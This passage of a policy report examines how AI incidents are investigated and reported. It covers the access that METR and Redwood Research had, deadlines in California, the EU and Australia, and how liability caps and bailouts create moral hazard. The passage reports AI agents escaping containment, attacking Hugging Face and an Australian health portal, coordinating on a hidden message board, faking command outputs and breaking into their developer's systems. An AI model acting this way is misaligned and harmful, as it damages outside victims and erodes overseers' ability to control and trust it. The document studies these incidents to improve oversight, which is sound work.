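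OpenAI was also partly at fault for the last stage, because it wrote to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

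A reporting deadline would have shortened the second stage but not the first, which was probably the longest. Finding such incidents requires searching the developer's records. By October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors and spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had warned more than 100 organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review went back to November 2025.

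Early notices will contain mistakes, as the one about credentials did even after four weeks. Developers could therefore send two notices. The first, sent within a day, would list what the victim should switch off and which passwords to change in case the worst is true. The second could give a fuller account once the developer has read the logs.

### What METR and Redwood Research could see

OpenAI brought in outsiders much sooner after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR to investigate. The two agreed on terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices.

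They were supposed to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and part of the message board that the agents had used. They asked for more and soon had about 285 transcripts. On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. They identified 15 about the attack, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and found three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

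For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The researchers could now link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. If the set had lacked the agents that wrote more than one message in 20, the chance of linking at least 99 would have been less than 4 per cent. The test is easy to run, and any investigator who receives a selection of records could use a version of it.

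METR also lists what the team could not do:

- It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted and locked away even from its own researchers.
- It could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not look for itself.
- OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the message boards of May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- Seven agreed questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its repairs would be enough.

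The last exclusion matters most to a regulator, who would mainly want to know whether the same thing could happen again. The team did talk in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand how the datasets came about.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. In return, METR could describe the terms of its access and state at the top whether OpenAI had cut anything important. METR stated that OpenAI had cut nothing important, except where the text noted otherwise. One commenter on the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the law to require access after serious incidents.

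### What investigators need on the first day

Preserving evidence comes first, because the system under investigation may be able to change it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the machines that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. Agents also faked the results of some of their own commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. Logs therefore belong on a separate system that agents cannot write to. Somebody also needs the authority to stop engineers from rebuilding a damaged server until an investigator has copied it. Copying takes minutes if the tools are ready.

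Logs need accurate times as well as complete entries. OpenAI's transcripts did not show when each action happened, and the company said it did not have enough time to reconstruct this. The researchers used the times when an agent had checked the clock and estimated the rest. In their tests, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds of the correct time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours, so an error that large could put events in the wrong order.

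Investigators then need the exact version of the model, with the same instructions and safeguards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Running the model lets investigators test possible causes. Suppose agents attack an outside server in 40 of 100 runs when their task is impossible, but in only two of 100 when it can be solved. The impossible tasks would then be a large part of the cause, and a developer could remove them. Transcripts alone cannot show this because they don't record what the same agent would have done with a different task. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the model, but it could have let investigators use a copy on machines with no outside connection.

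Investigators also need to be able to interpret the records and handle them safely. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits to have AI models read the transcripts. In a separate trial that began on 21 July, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This is slower than copying the files to an investigator's own office, but it prevents leaks from that office.

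### Reporting deadlines in California, Europe and Australia

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Proposals published in November 2026 would shorten the time allowed for reporting. A 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

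But the law would probably not have applied. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the law had applied, the report would have gone to officials in California, who have no duty to warn the Australian government. A shorter reporting deadline does little for foreign victims unless the developer also has to notify them.

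In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. Counted from 12 August, the deadline for reporting a breach would have been 17 August.

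On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. These included a new regulator, a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm, and compulsory incident reports by a fixed deadline, though the government has not chosen how long that deadline will be. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This protection is sensible because a developer is often the only one who knows about an incident and could otherwise gain by not looking for it. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* reports that the government is also considering whether to make developers accept independent evaluation of their models.

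### The Commission's powers to ask and to test

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act go further than a duty to report by letting the European Commission start an inquiry itself. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer. If the information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that affects the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's online interface or other technical means.

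Before these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission could only ask developers for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model in May, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer. The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into those about safety, outside testing and monitoring, and those about training data and copyright.

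On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

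The questions came nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack, soon enough to help with writing rules but far too late for an emergency. Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step, and the Commission does not seem to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. Neither article mentions entering a developer's offices, questioning its engineers or ordering it to keep evidence. METR and Redwood, who had access by invitation, spoke to more people and got more of the raw records than these articles clearly entitle the Commission to.

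### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company could start within the hour. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right, because an evaluator given selected material for a set question is less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody planned to show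 them. One OpenAI team came across the agents' message board that way in May.

Under Apollo's agreement, six people will spend four months checking, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may not publish something it knows only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had for the monitoring trial, which did not let them independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. But the agreement covers planned assessments, and an evaluator who wanted to set that work aside to examine a new incident would presumably have to ask permission.

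### Valuing collateral before the run

Central banks can lend on the day of a run because they have already done the work that takes time. When a bank pledges loans in advance, the central bank checks that the bank owns them, estimates what they would sell for and decides how much to lend against them. Supervisors also examine the bank's books in normal times, so officials already know something about the bank when it urgently needs to borrow.

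Silicon Valley Bank lacked this preparation when depositors ran in March 2023. It owned many securities that the Federal Reserve would have accepted as collateral, but the Fed's review of the bank's failure found that it had pledged little collateral to the Fed, had not tested its ability to borrow in 2022, and could not move its securities quickly enough during the run.

A developer could prepare in a similar way by agreeing on terms of access, approving a list of investigators and setting up their accounts, and keeping a register of every model version it runs, including those it never sells. Twice a year, an examiner could then choose an old test run at random and time how long the developer takes to produce the full record. After the Hugging Face attack, 17 days passed between the agreement with METR and the first nearly complete set of transcripts. A drill in the spring might have revealed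 the missing times and the difficulty of finding all the relevant agents.

Central banks lend less than the collateral is worth, which protects them if they have valued it wrongly, but investigators have no similar margin when evidence is missing. A thousand other logs may not make up for the loss of the one that shows how an agent got out. Models also change faster than a bank's loans, so an investigator may learn little about the model running in June from an examination done in January.

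### Trade secrets, security and who pays

Developers object that outsiders will learn how they build their models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument after METR studied how fast the company was improving its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could report its estimates. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to develop AI faster.

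That is a fair reason not to publish sensitive information, but it doesn't justify withholding it from an investigator. US bank examiners see a bank's most sensitive accounts and by law keep their reports confidential. An AI investigator could work the same way and publish only the conclusions, the gaps in the evidence and the steps other companies should take. The public would have to trust the investigator, so it matters who appoints and pays them.

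The security objection is stronger for model weights than for logs, because every extra person with access to the weights could leak them, as happened with LLaMA. But an investigator can run a model without having a copy of its weights. Logs are less dangerous overall, but those from July contained stolen passwords and working attacks, so they need the same locked rooms and company devices.

Dependence on the developer is harder to fix. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. METR takes no fees, but it still needs companies to invite it in, which gives it a reason to be polite. Its researchers admitted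 that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and cuts, though they stand by their conclusions.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees need to know in advance what they may tell investigators.

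Licensed auditors would solve part of the problem. A public body would approve them and could withdraw a licence for careless or biased work. But if developers still chose their auditors, they could pick the most lenient. Banking has a better arrangement. National banks in the United States pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which sends its own examiners, and a bank cannot replace one it dislikes. A levy on frontier developers could likewise pay for auditors assigned by a regulator. The regulator would have to compete with the developers' salaries to hire qualified people.

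Air accident investigations offer a way to use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer control. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, can take charge of wreckage and records and demand testimony. It brings in engineers from the aircraft's manufacturer, but they work under its direction, and it keeps out the manufacturer's lawyers and insurers. People who sue over a crash can use the board's factual findings but not its conclusion about the cause, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

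## OpenAI's 2025 backstop remark, nuclear liability law and moral hazard

If the state stands ready to help in an AI emergency, developers may do less to prevent one because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A government could promise a developer money if it runs short, a cap on what it owes after an accident, or help stopping a system it can no longer control. Politicians have argued mostly about the money, but the other two promises have more to do with how carefully a developer contains its models.

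### The backstop remark and the replies

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in an interview that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to finance its data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*, she said that a guarantee "allows the financing to happen", lowers its cost and lets a company borrow more against the same asset. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked if she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment".

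Within hours, Friar withdrew the word "backstop", writing in a post that it had "muddied the point", as quoted in ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quotes another part of her clarification, which called for "the private sector and government playing their part". Her clarification did not rule out a guarantee. The next day, Sam Altman ruled out government guarantees, writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

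David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, promised "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Unnamed officials confirmed that the administration was not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that OpenAI had also lobbied the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity. This is compatible with Altman's denial, which covered OpenAI's own data centres, and he acknowledged discussing guarantees for American chip factories. Weeks later, Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession". Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big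 Tech Billionaires*, a report by opponents of corporate concentration, treats Sacks's remark as an early hint of a bailout, though the remark could have been an ordinary forecast.

In a letter described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared OpenAI to firms that take on debt, make risky bets and then demand a rescue. She also suggested that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy. No published evidence shows what OpenAI intended, but a large borrower can come to expect a rescue without having planned for one.

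By mid-2026 OpenAI was offering the government shares. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* put the proposed stake at 5 per cent, worth nearly $43 billion. Altman wanted rival developers to contribute the same percentage to a public fund. The government received its AIG shares in return for a rescue, but it would own part of OpenAI before any crisis. The Decoder notes that this would give it a shareholder's reason to spend public money on saving the company.

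Opponents of a bailout have since tried to commit Congress in advance to refusing one. On 29 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution with 11 other Democrats, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The draft text (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, public capital and debt guarantees for insolvent AI firms, and would send the firms through ordinary bankruptcy. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to embrace the idea. In November, Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar Senate resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

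The resolution's prospects have improved. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in *‘Let Them Fail’*, Manríquez (2026) expects Waters to lead the House Financial Services Committee. But the resolution would have no legal force. The Dodd-Frank Act already bars emergency Fed loans to insolvent firms, though Congress could change the law in a panic. A promise to let a developer fail is believable only if the country can bear the failure.

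### What a guarantee does to a builder's choices

Friar was right that a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing and increases the amount a company can borrow. These effects can also make a bad investment attractive to its owners. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has an even chance of being worth $14 billion or $5 billion. On average it is worth $9.5 billion, so it isn't worth building. The table excludes ordinary interest, and lenders in it charge only enough to cover their expected losses.

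| Billions of dollars | No guarantee | Government guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' money | 4 | 2 |
| Borrowed money | 6 | 8 |
| Repayment if the project succeeds | 7 | 8 |
| Left for owners if it succeeds | 7 | 6 |
| Left for owners if it fails | 0 | 0 |
| Owners' average gain | −0.5 | 1 |
| Taxpayers' average loss | 0 | 1.5 |

Without the guarantee, lenders recover only $5 billion if the project fails, so they ask for $7 billion if it succeeds. The owners would then lose money on average, so they don't build. With the guarantee, taxpayers cover the lenders' $3 billion shortfall, and the owners gain $1 billion on average even though the project destroys $0.5 billion of value.

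There is good evidence that banks respond to guarantees in this way. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (2014), Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler found that German savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers after losing their state guarantees following a legal challenge. No comparable study exists for AI developers, and it is only a theory that a developer expecting a financial rescue would neglect safety. A guarantee would certainly help it build more, but its managers could still lose their reputations and jobs after an accident.

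### Keeping services running without rescuing shareholders

The case for public money is strongest when customers cannot switch quickly. If a hospital or a payments company relies on one developer's model, a sudden bankruptcy could interrupt its work just as the Fable order did. Such customers need the servers to stay on while they move to another supplier, whether or not the developer's shareholders keep their investment.

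Some critics of bailouts doubt that an AI failure would spread as a bank failure does. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between banks and technology companies, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. The Open Markets Institute argues that a collapse would not carry a comparable risk of financial contagion. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, also opposes bailouts but warns that trouble at one company could quickly reach the rest, because chipmakers, cloud companies and developers own parts of one another. He adds that private lenders have invested pension and insurance money in the boom.

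The companies have large financial ties to one another. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, an opinion article by Horowitz against bailouts, cites IMF figures for 14 deals since 2023 in which companies invested in their own customers or suppliers. The deals involved about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt. These ties support Ramzanali's worry, but they don't by themselves mean that the government should rescue a developer. If the danger is a run on sound lenders, the Fed can lend to them against good collateral without rescuing the developer.

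Ramzanali would attach public benefits, such as shares for taxpayers, to any relief the government provided. The shares would give taxpayers part of any recovery, but they would also create the problem The Decoder describes, in which a shareholder has an interest in a second rescue. Ramzanali also proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud.

Britain has shown how to protect customers without protecting owners. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, its owners lost the company, but the government paid for administrators to keep supplying about 1.5 million households, and a rival later took them over. An AI developer's customers would be harder to transfer because another company's model will answer differently, whereas electricity is the same from any supplier.

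### What bank-style resolution could do for a developer

Large US banks must write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how the authorities could wind them down without a rescue. The largest international banks must also have enough shares and long-term debt to absorb heavy losses. When a bank fails, the authorities can write off that debt or turn it into shares, and the bank's branches and payment systems can stay open.

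Suppose a developer's assets are worth 100. It owes 60 to ordinary creditors and 30 to holders of loss-absorbing bonds, so its equity is 10. If the assets fall to 75, the shareholders lose everything and the bondholders become the new owners, with equity of 15. The company can still pay its ordinary creditors the 60 it owes them, so it is solvent again without public money.

But converting bonds into shares brings in no new cash, and the developer still has to pay for servers. If it spends $10 million a day on serving customers, 90 days would cost $900 million. It would have to set that money aside or prepay for computing time while it was financially healthy. The plan would also need retention bonuses for key staff and a tested arrangement for another company to run the model.

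The plan should also specify who may buy the weights. A bankruptcy court normally tries to get creditors the best price, but a high bidder might have poor security or plan to remove the model's safeguards. Until the sale, somebody has to pay the guards and engineers who protect the weights, or the weights could leak.

Experience with banks gives reason for caution, because officials under pressure may not follow a prepared plan. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS with state support instead of using Credit Suisse's resolution plan. Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs, while one class of its bonds absorbed about 16 billion francs in losses.

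### When a liability cap makes a precaution unprofitable

Liability affects a developer's precautions more directly than a bailout does. Suppose that spending $60 million a year on better containment would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected yearly loss would fall from $200 million to $100 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. A developer liable for all the damage would therefore buy it.

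If the law limits the developer's liability to $5 billion, the precaution saves it only $50 million a year, so it does not spend the $60 million. People outside the company then face an extra $50 million a year of expected losses that they cannot recover from it. Any cap below $6 billion would lead the developer to skip the precaution. Bankruptcy has the same effect, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A developer with assets of $5 billion cannot pay more than that, however much it owes, so removing the cap would not be enough to make it take the precaution.

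Some critics see recent US policy as hidden support for developers. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force recommended limiting regulatory liability for cyber incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call such relief a covert bailout and say it protects developers from damages for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a think tank's newsletter, describes narrower regulatory relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. On that description, victims could still sue the developer. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* criticises senators for a separate proposed law that would limit major technology firms' liability.

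### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At the time, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, while a government study estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Companies would not build reactors on those terms. The Act added $500 million of government cover and barred claims above the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's cover with money from the industry.

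The owner of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner in the scheme pays up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if claims and legal costs require it. No owner has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors taking part, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that amount, the Price-Anderson Act requires Congress to consider what further compensation is necessary, but guarantees no particular sum. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

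A $10 billion nuclear accident would fall within this limit, but the responsible company would not pay most of the bill. Insurance would cover the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. If the company owned one reactor and a precaution cut the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, its expected share would fall by only $1 million a year. Its main reasons to be careful are the risk of losing the reactor, the regulator, and pressure from the other owners, who would have to pay for its mistake.

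Nuclear operators do press one another to run their plants safely, but the liability law may not be the main reason. Shared liability began in 1975, and the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the operators policed one another because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

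The evidence on the Act's effects is limited. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, so the first layer worked, but no US accident has required the second. Economists' estimates of the cap's value to the industry vary enormously and depend on assumptions about extremely rare accidents. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million per reactor per year after the reforms of 1988, while the Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated about $600,000.

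Neither estimate measures whether the cap made operators careless. The cap covers every commercial reactor, so researchers have no uncapped plants to compare. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that safety worsened when utilities sold plants to companies with a stronger profit motive, and some signs that it improved. Such an owner loses a lot of revenue in a shutdown, which may explain the result. The prospect of a similar loss could encourage care at an AI developer, provided an accident would take its product offline.

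### Government as AI insurer of last resort

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several private insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Insurers prefer losses that occur separately, but one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a nuclear-style arrangement in which frontier developers would be liable for catastrophic accidents even without negligence, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. The second nuclear layer, a shared pool, would be harder to copy because it would have so few members. If five developers shared the same $9.5 billion, each would owe $1.9 billion. That would give them a strong reason to monitor one another, but as rivals they would resist showing each other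 their security.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes requiring developers to pay the government for cover against losses too large for any insurer. The fee would depend on risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honesty, the scheme would reward experts whose answers were more common than the group had predicted. The fees could help pay for safety research. Nobody has tried this for AI, and experts who share a mistaken belief could be rewarded for giving the same wrong answer.

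The old nuclear scheme shows how a cheaper version could go wrong. The government charged operators $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of a reactor's heat output, or about $90,000 a year for a large reactor. Operators could not lower the fee by running their plants more safely.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 is a closer model for public reinsurance. Congress passed it after insurers withdrew terrorism cover following the September 2001 attacks. The government promises to pay most of an insurer's losses above a threshold, and can recover money from policyholders later. The program kept cover available and has never had to pay a claim. But free reinsurance would create more moral hazard in AI, because a developer has far more influence over its own model than an office owner has over terrorists.

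### Does a public off switch weaken private containment?

If officials can cut off a runaway system, the developer may spend less on keeping it contained. In the earlier example, suppose the developer is liable for all damage, but a public shutdown prevents that damage entirely in nine cases out of ten. The precaution then saves only $10 million a year in expected damage, which is less than it costs, so the developer does not buy it. Judged by that saving alone, society would not want the developer to buy it either, because a reliable public response makes some private precautions unnecessary.

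The shutdown may be less reliable than the developer thinks. The precaution is worth its cost if the shutdown works in fewer than four cases out of ten. At three in ten, the precaution saves $70 million. The success rate may well be below four in ten for a system whose weights could be copied elsewhere before officials act, so a developer should never count on a public shutdown when deciding how well to guard its weights.

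Unlike a loan, a shutdown also hurts the developer. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of Fable 5 and could not be sure that customers would return. In the nine-in-ten example, a developer would still buy the precaution if each shutdown cost it more than $5 billion. Fully compensating developers would remove this incentive, but compensating a data centre's innocent tenants would not, because the tenants do not decide how to contain the agent.

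No study has measured whether a public shutdown power makes AI developers careless. The closest evidence comes from other emergencies in which the state provides physical help. Baylis and Boomhower (2023) found in *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* that the expected value of public firefighting can exceed 20 per cent of a home's value in the riskiest places. Owners do not pay that cost, so they have less reason to avoid building there. The study measures the size of the subsidy but not how careless it makes people.

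### Reasons to hide an incident

A shutdown that hurts the developer encourages care before an incident, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep quiet after one. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI firms often disclosed agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. This doesn't establish why the firms delayed. OpenAI's explanation for part of its delay in disclosing the Medicare breach is plausible, and the company eventually reported the breach itself.

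The prospect of a long shutdown can give a company a strong incentive to hide an incident. As a rough example, suppose a company earns $20 million a day and expects an 18-day shutdown if it reports, which would cost it $360 million. If it hides the incident, it has a one-in-four chance of being caught and facing the same shutdown plus a fine. Hiding is cheaper unless the fine exceeds $1.08 billion, which would take 540 days to build up at the $2 million a day in H.R. 9917. For a two-day shutdown, the threshold falls to $120 million. Short, renewable orders therefore make honest reporting more likely and limit the cost of false alarms.

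Other proposals could make the problem worse. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the AI development of a company facing an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company might fear losing months of development more than a brief outage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a business group's roadmap that combines compulsory incident reports with a government power to halt dangerous models. The reports would be much less reliable if any of them could trigger a halt.

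Banks face a similar problem at the discount window, where the Fed lends to individual banks against collateral. A bank may stay away because others could take its borrowing as a sign of trouble. In *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015) compared what banks bid for loans at special Fed auctions with what they would have paid at the window. Banks were willing to pay a premium of about 0.44 percentage points to avoid the window, which rose to 1.26 points after Lehman failed. On a $1 billion loan for a month, the larger premium comes to about $1 million.

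Banks had reason to worry about publicity. In *Managing Stigma During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Anbil studied banks that had borrowed from a US government agency during the Depression. When newspapers published some of the borrowers' names in 1932, those banks lost 5 to 7 per cent more of their deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret. But stigma does not always stop banks from borrowing. In the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, they borrowed a record of more than $150 billion at the Federal Reserve's discount window.

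The evidence from banking is empirical and fairly strong, but applying it to AI requires inference. A developer that hides a breach leaves other organisations exposed through stolen passwords and unrepaired flaws, whereas a bank that avoids borrowing from the Fed mostly endangers itself and its creditors. The harm to others justifies a legal duty to warn victims, which would make little sense for a bank deciding whether to borrow.

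The Fed's auctions reduced stigma partly because many banks took part at once, so borrowing no longer singled out any one bank. Regular reports of minor incidents from every developer could reduce the stigma of reporting in the same way. NASA has run a similar system for aviation since 1976, collecting confidential safety reports from pilots and others. A prompt report can protect a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People have sent in well over a million reports, which shows that limited protection can bring problems to light, though pilots reporting their own mistakes have less at stake than a company with billions in sales.

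Newsroom America reports that the White House task force urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily and in good faith. Agencies should withhold this protection from companies that fail to warn victims, because otherwise those companies would lose nothing by staying silent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for publicly reporting incidents that occur before release. Publishing company names after a delay, as the Fed does with discount-window borrowers after about two years, would allow outside scrutiny without turning each report into an immediate scandal.

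### Testing the remedies

Four remedies could restore a developer's reasons for care: risk-based premiums, fines, proof that it can shut its systems down, and losses for owners and managers. The developer with liability capped at $5 billion stands to save only $50 million from a precaution that costs $60 million, so a remedy would have to make the precaution worth at least another $10 million to it.

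A premium based on the full expected damage would be enough to make the developer buy the precaution. It would pay $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, saving $100 million even though the law capped its liability to victims. This works only if the insurer recognizes the reduction in risk. If its estimate captured only half of the reduction, the premium would fall by $50 million and the developer would not buy the precaution. Banking shows how hard it is to price risk this way. US deposit insurance had flat premiums until 1993, and from 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten insured banks paid nothing, because the fund was full and the law stopped the FDIC from charging banks it considered safe. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the centuries of bank failures they can learn from.

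Fines after a disaster do little when the company is already bankrupt. A fine for lacking the precaution can be imposed before a disaster and can be fairly small. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of finding the gap each year, a fine of just over $40 million would make up the missing $10 million. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests a related approach, in which courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Both approaches depend on somebody discovering the problem, and heavy penalties for near misses could make developers hide them. The case for using either approach in AI is still theoretical.

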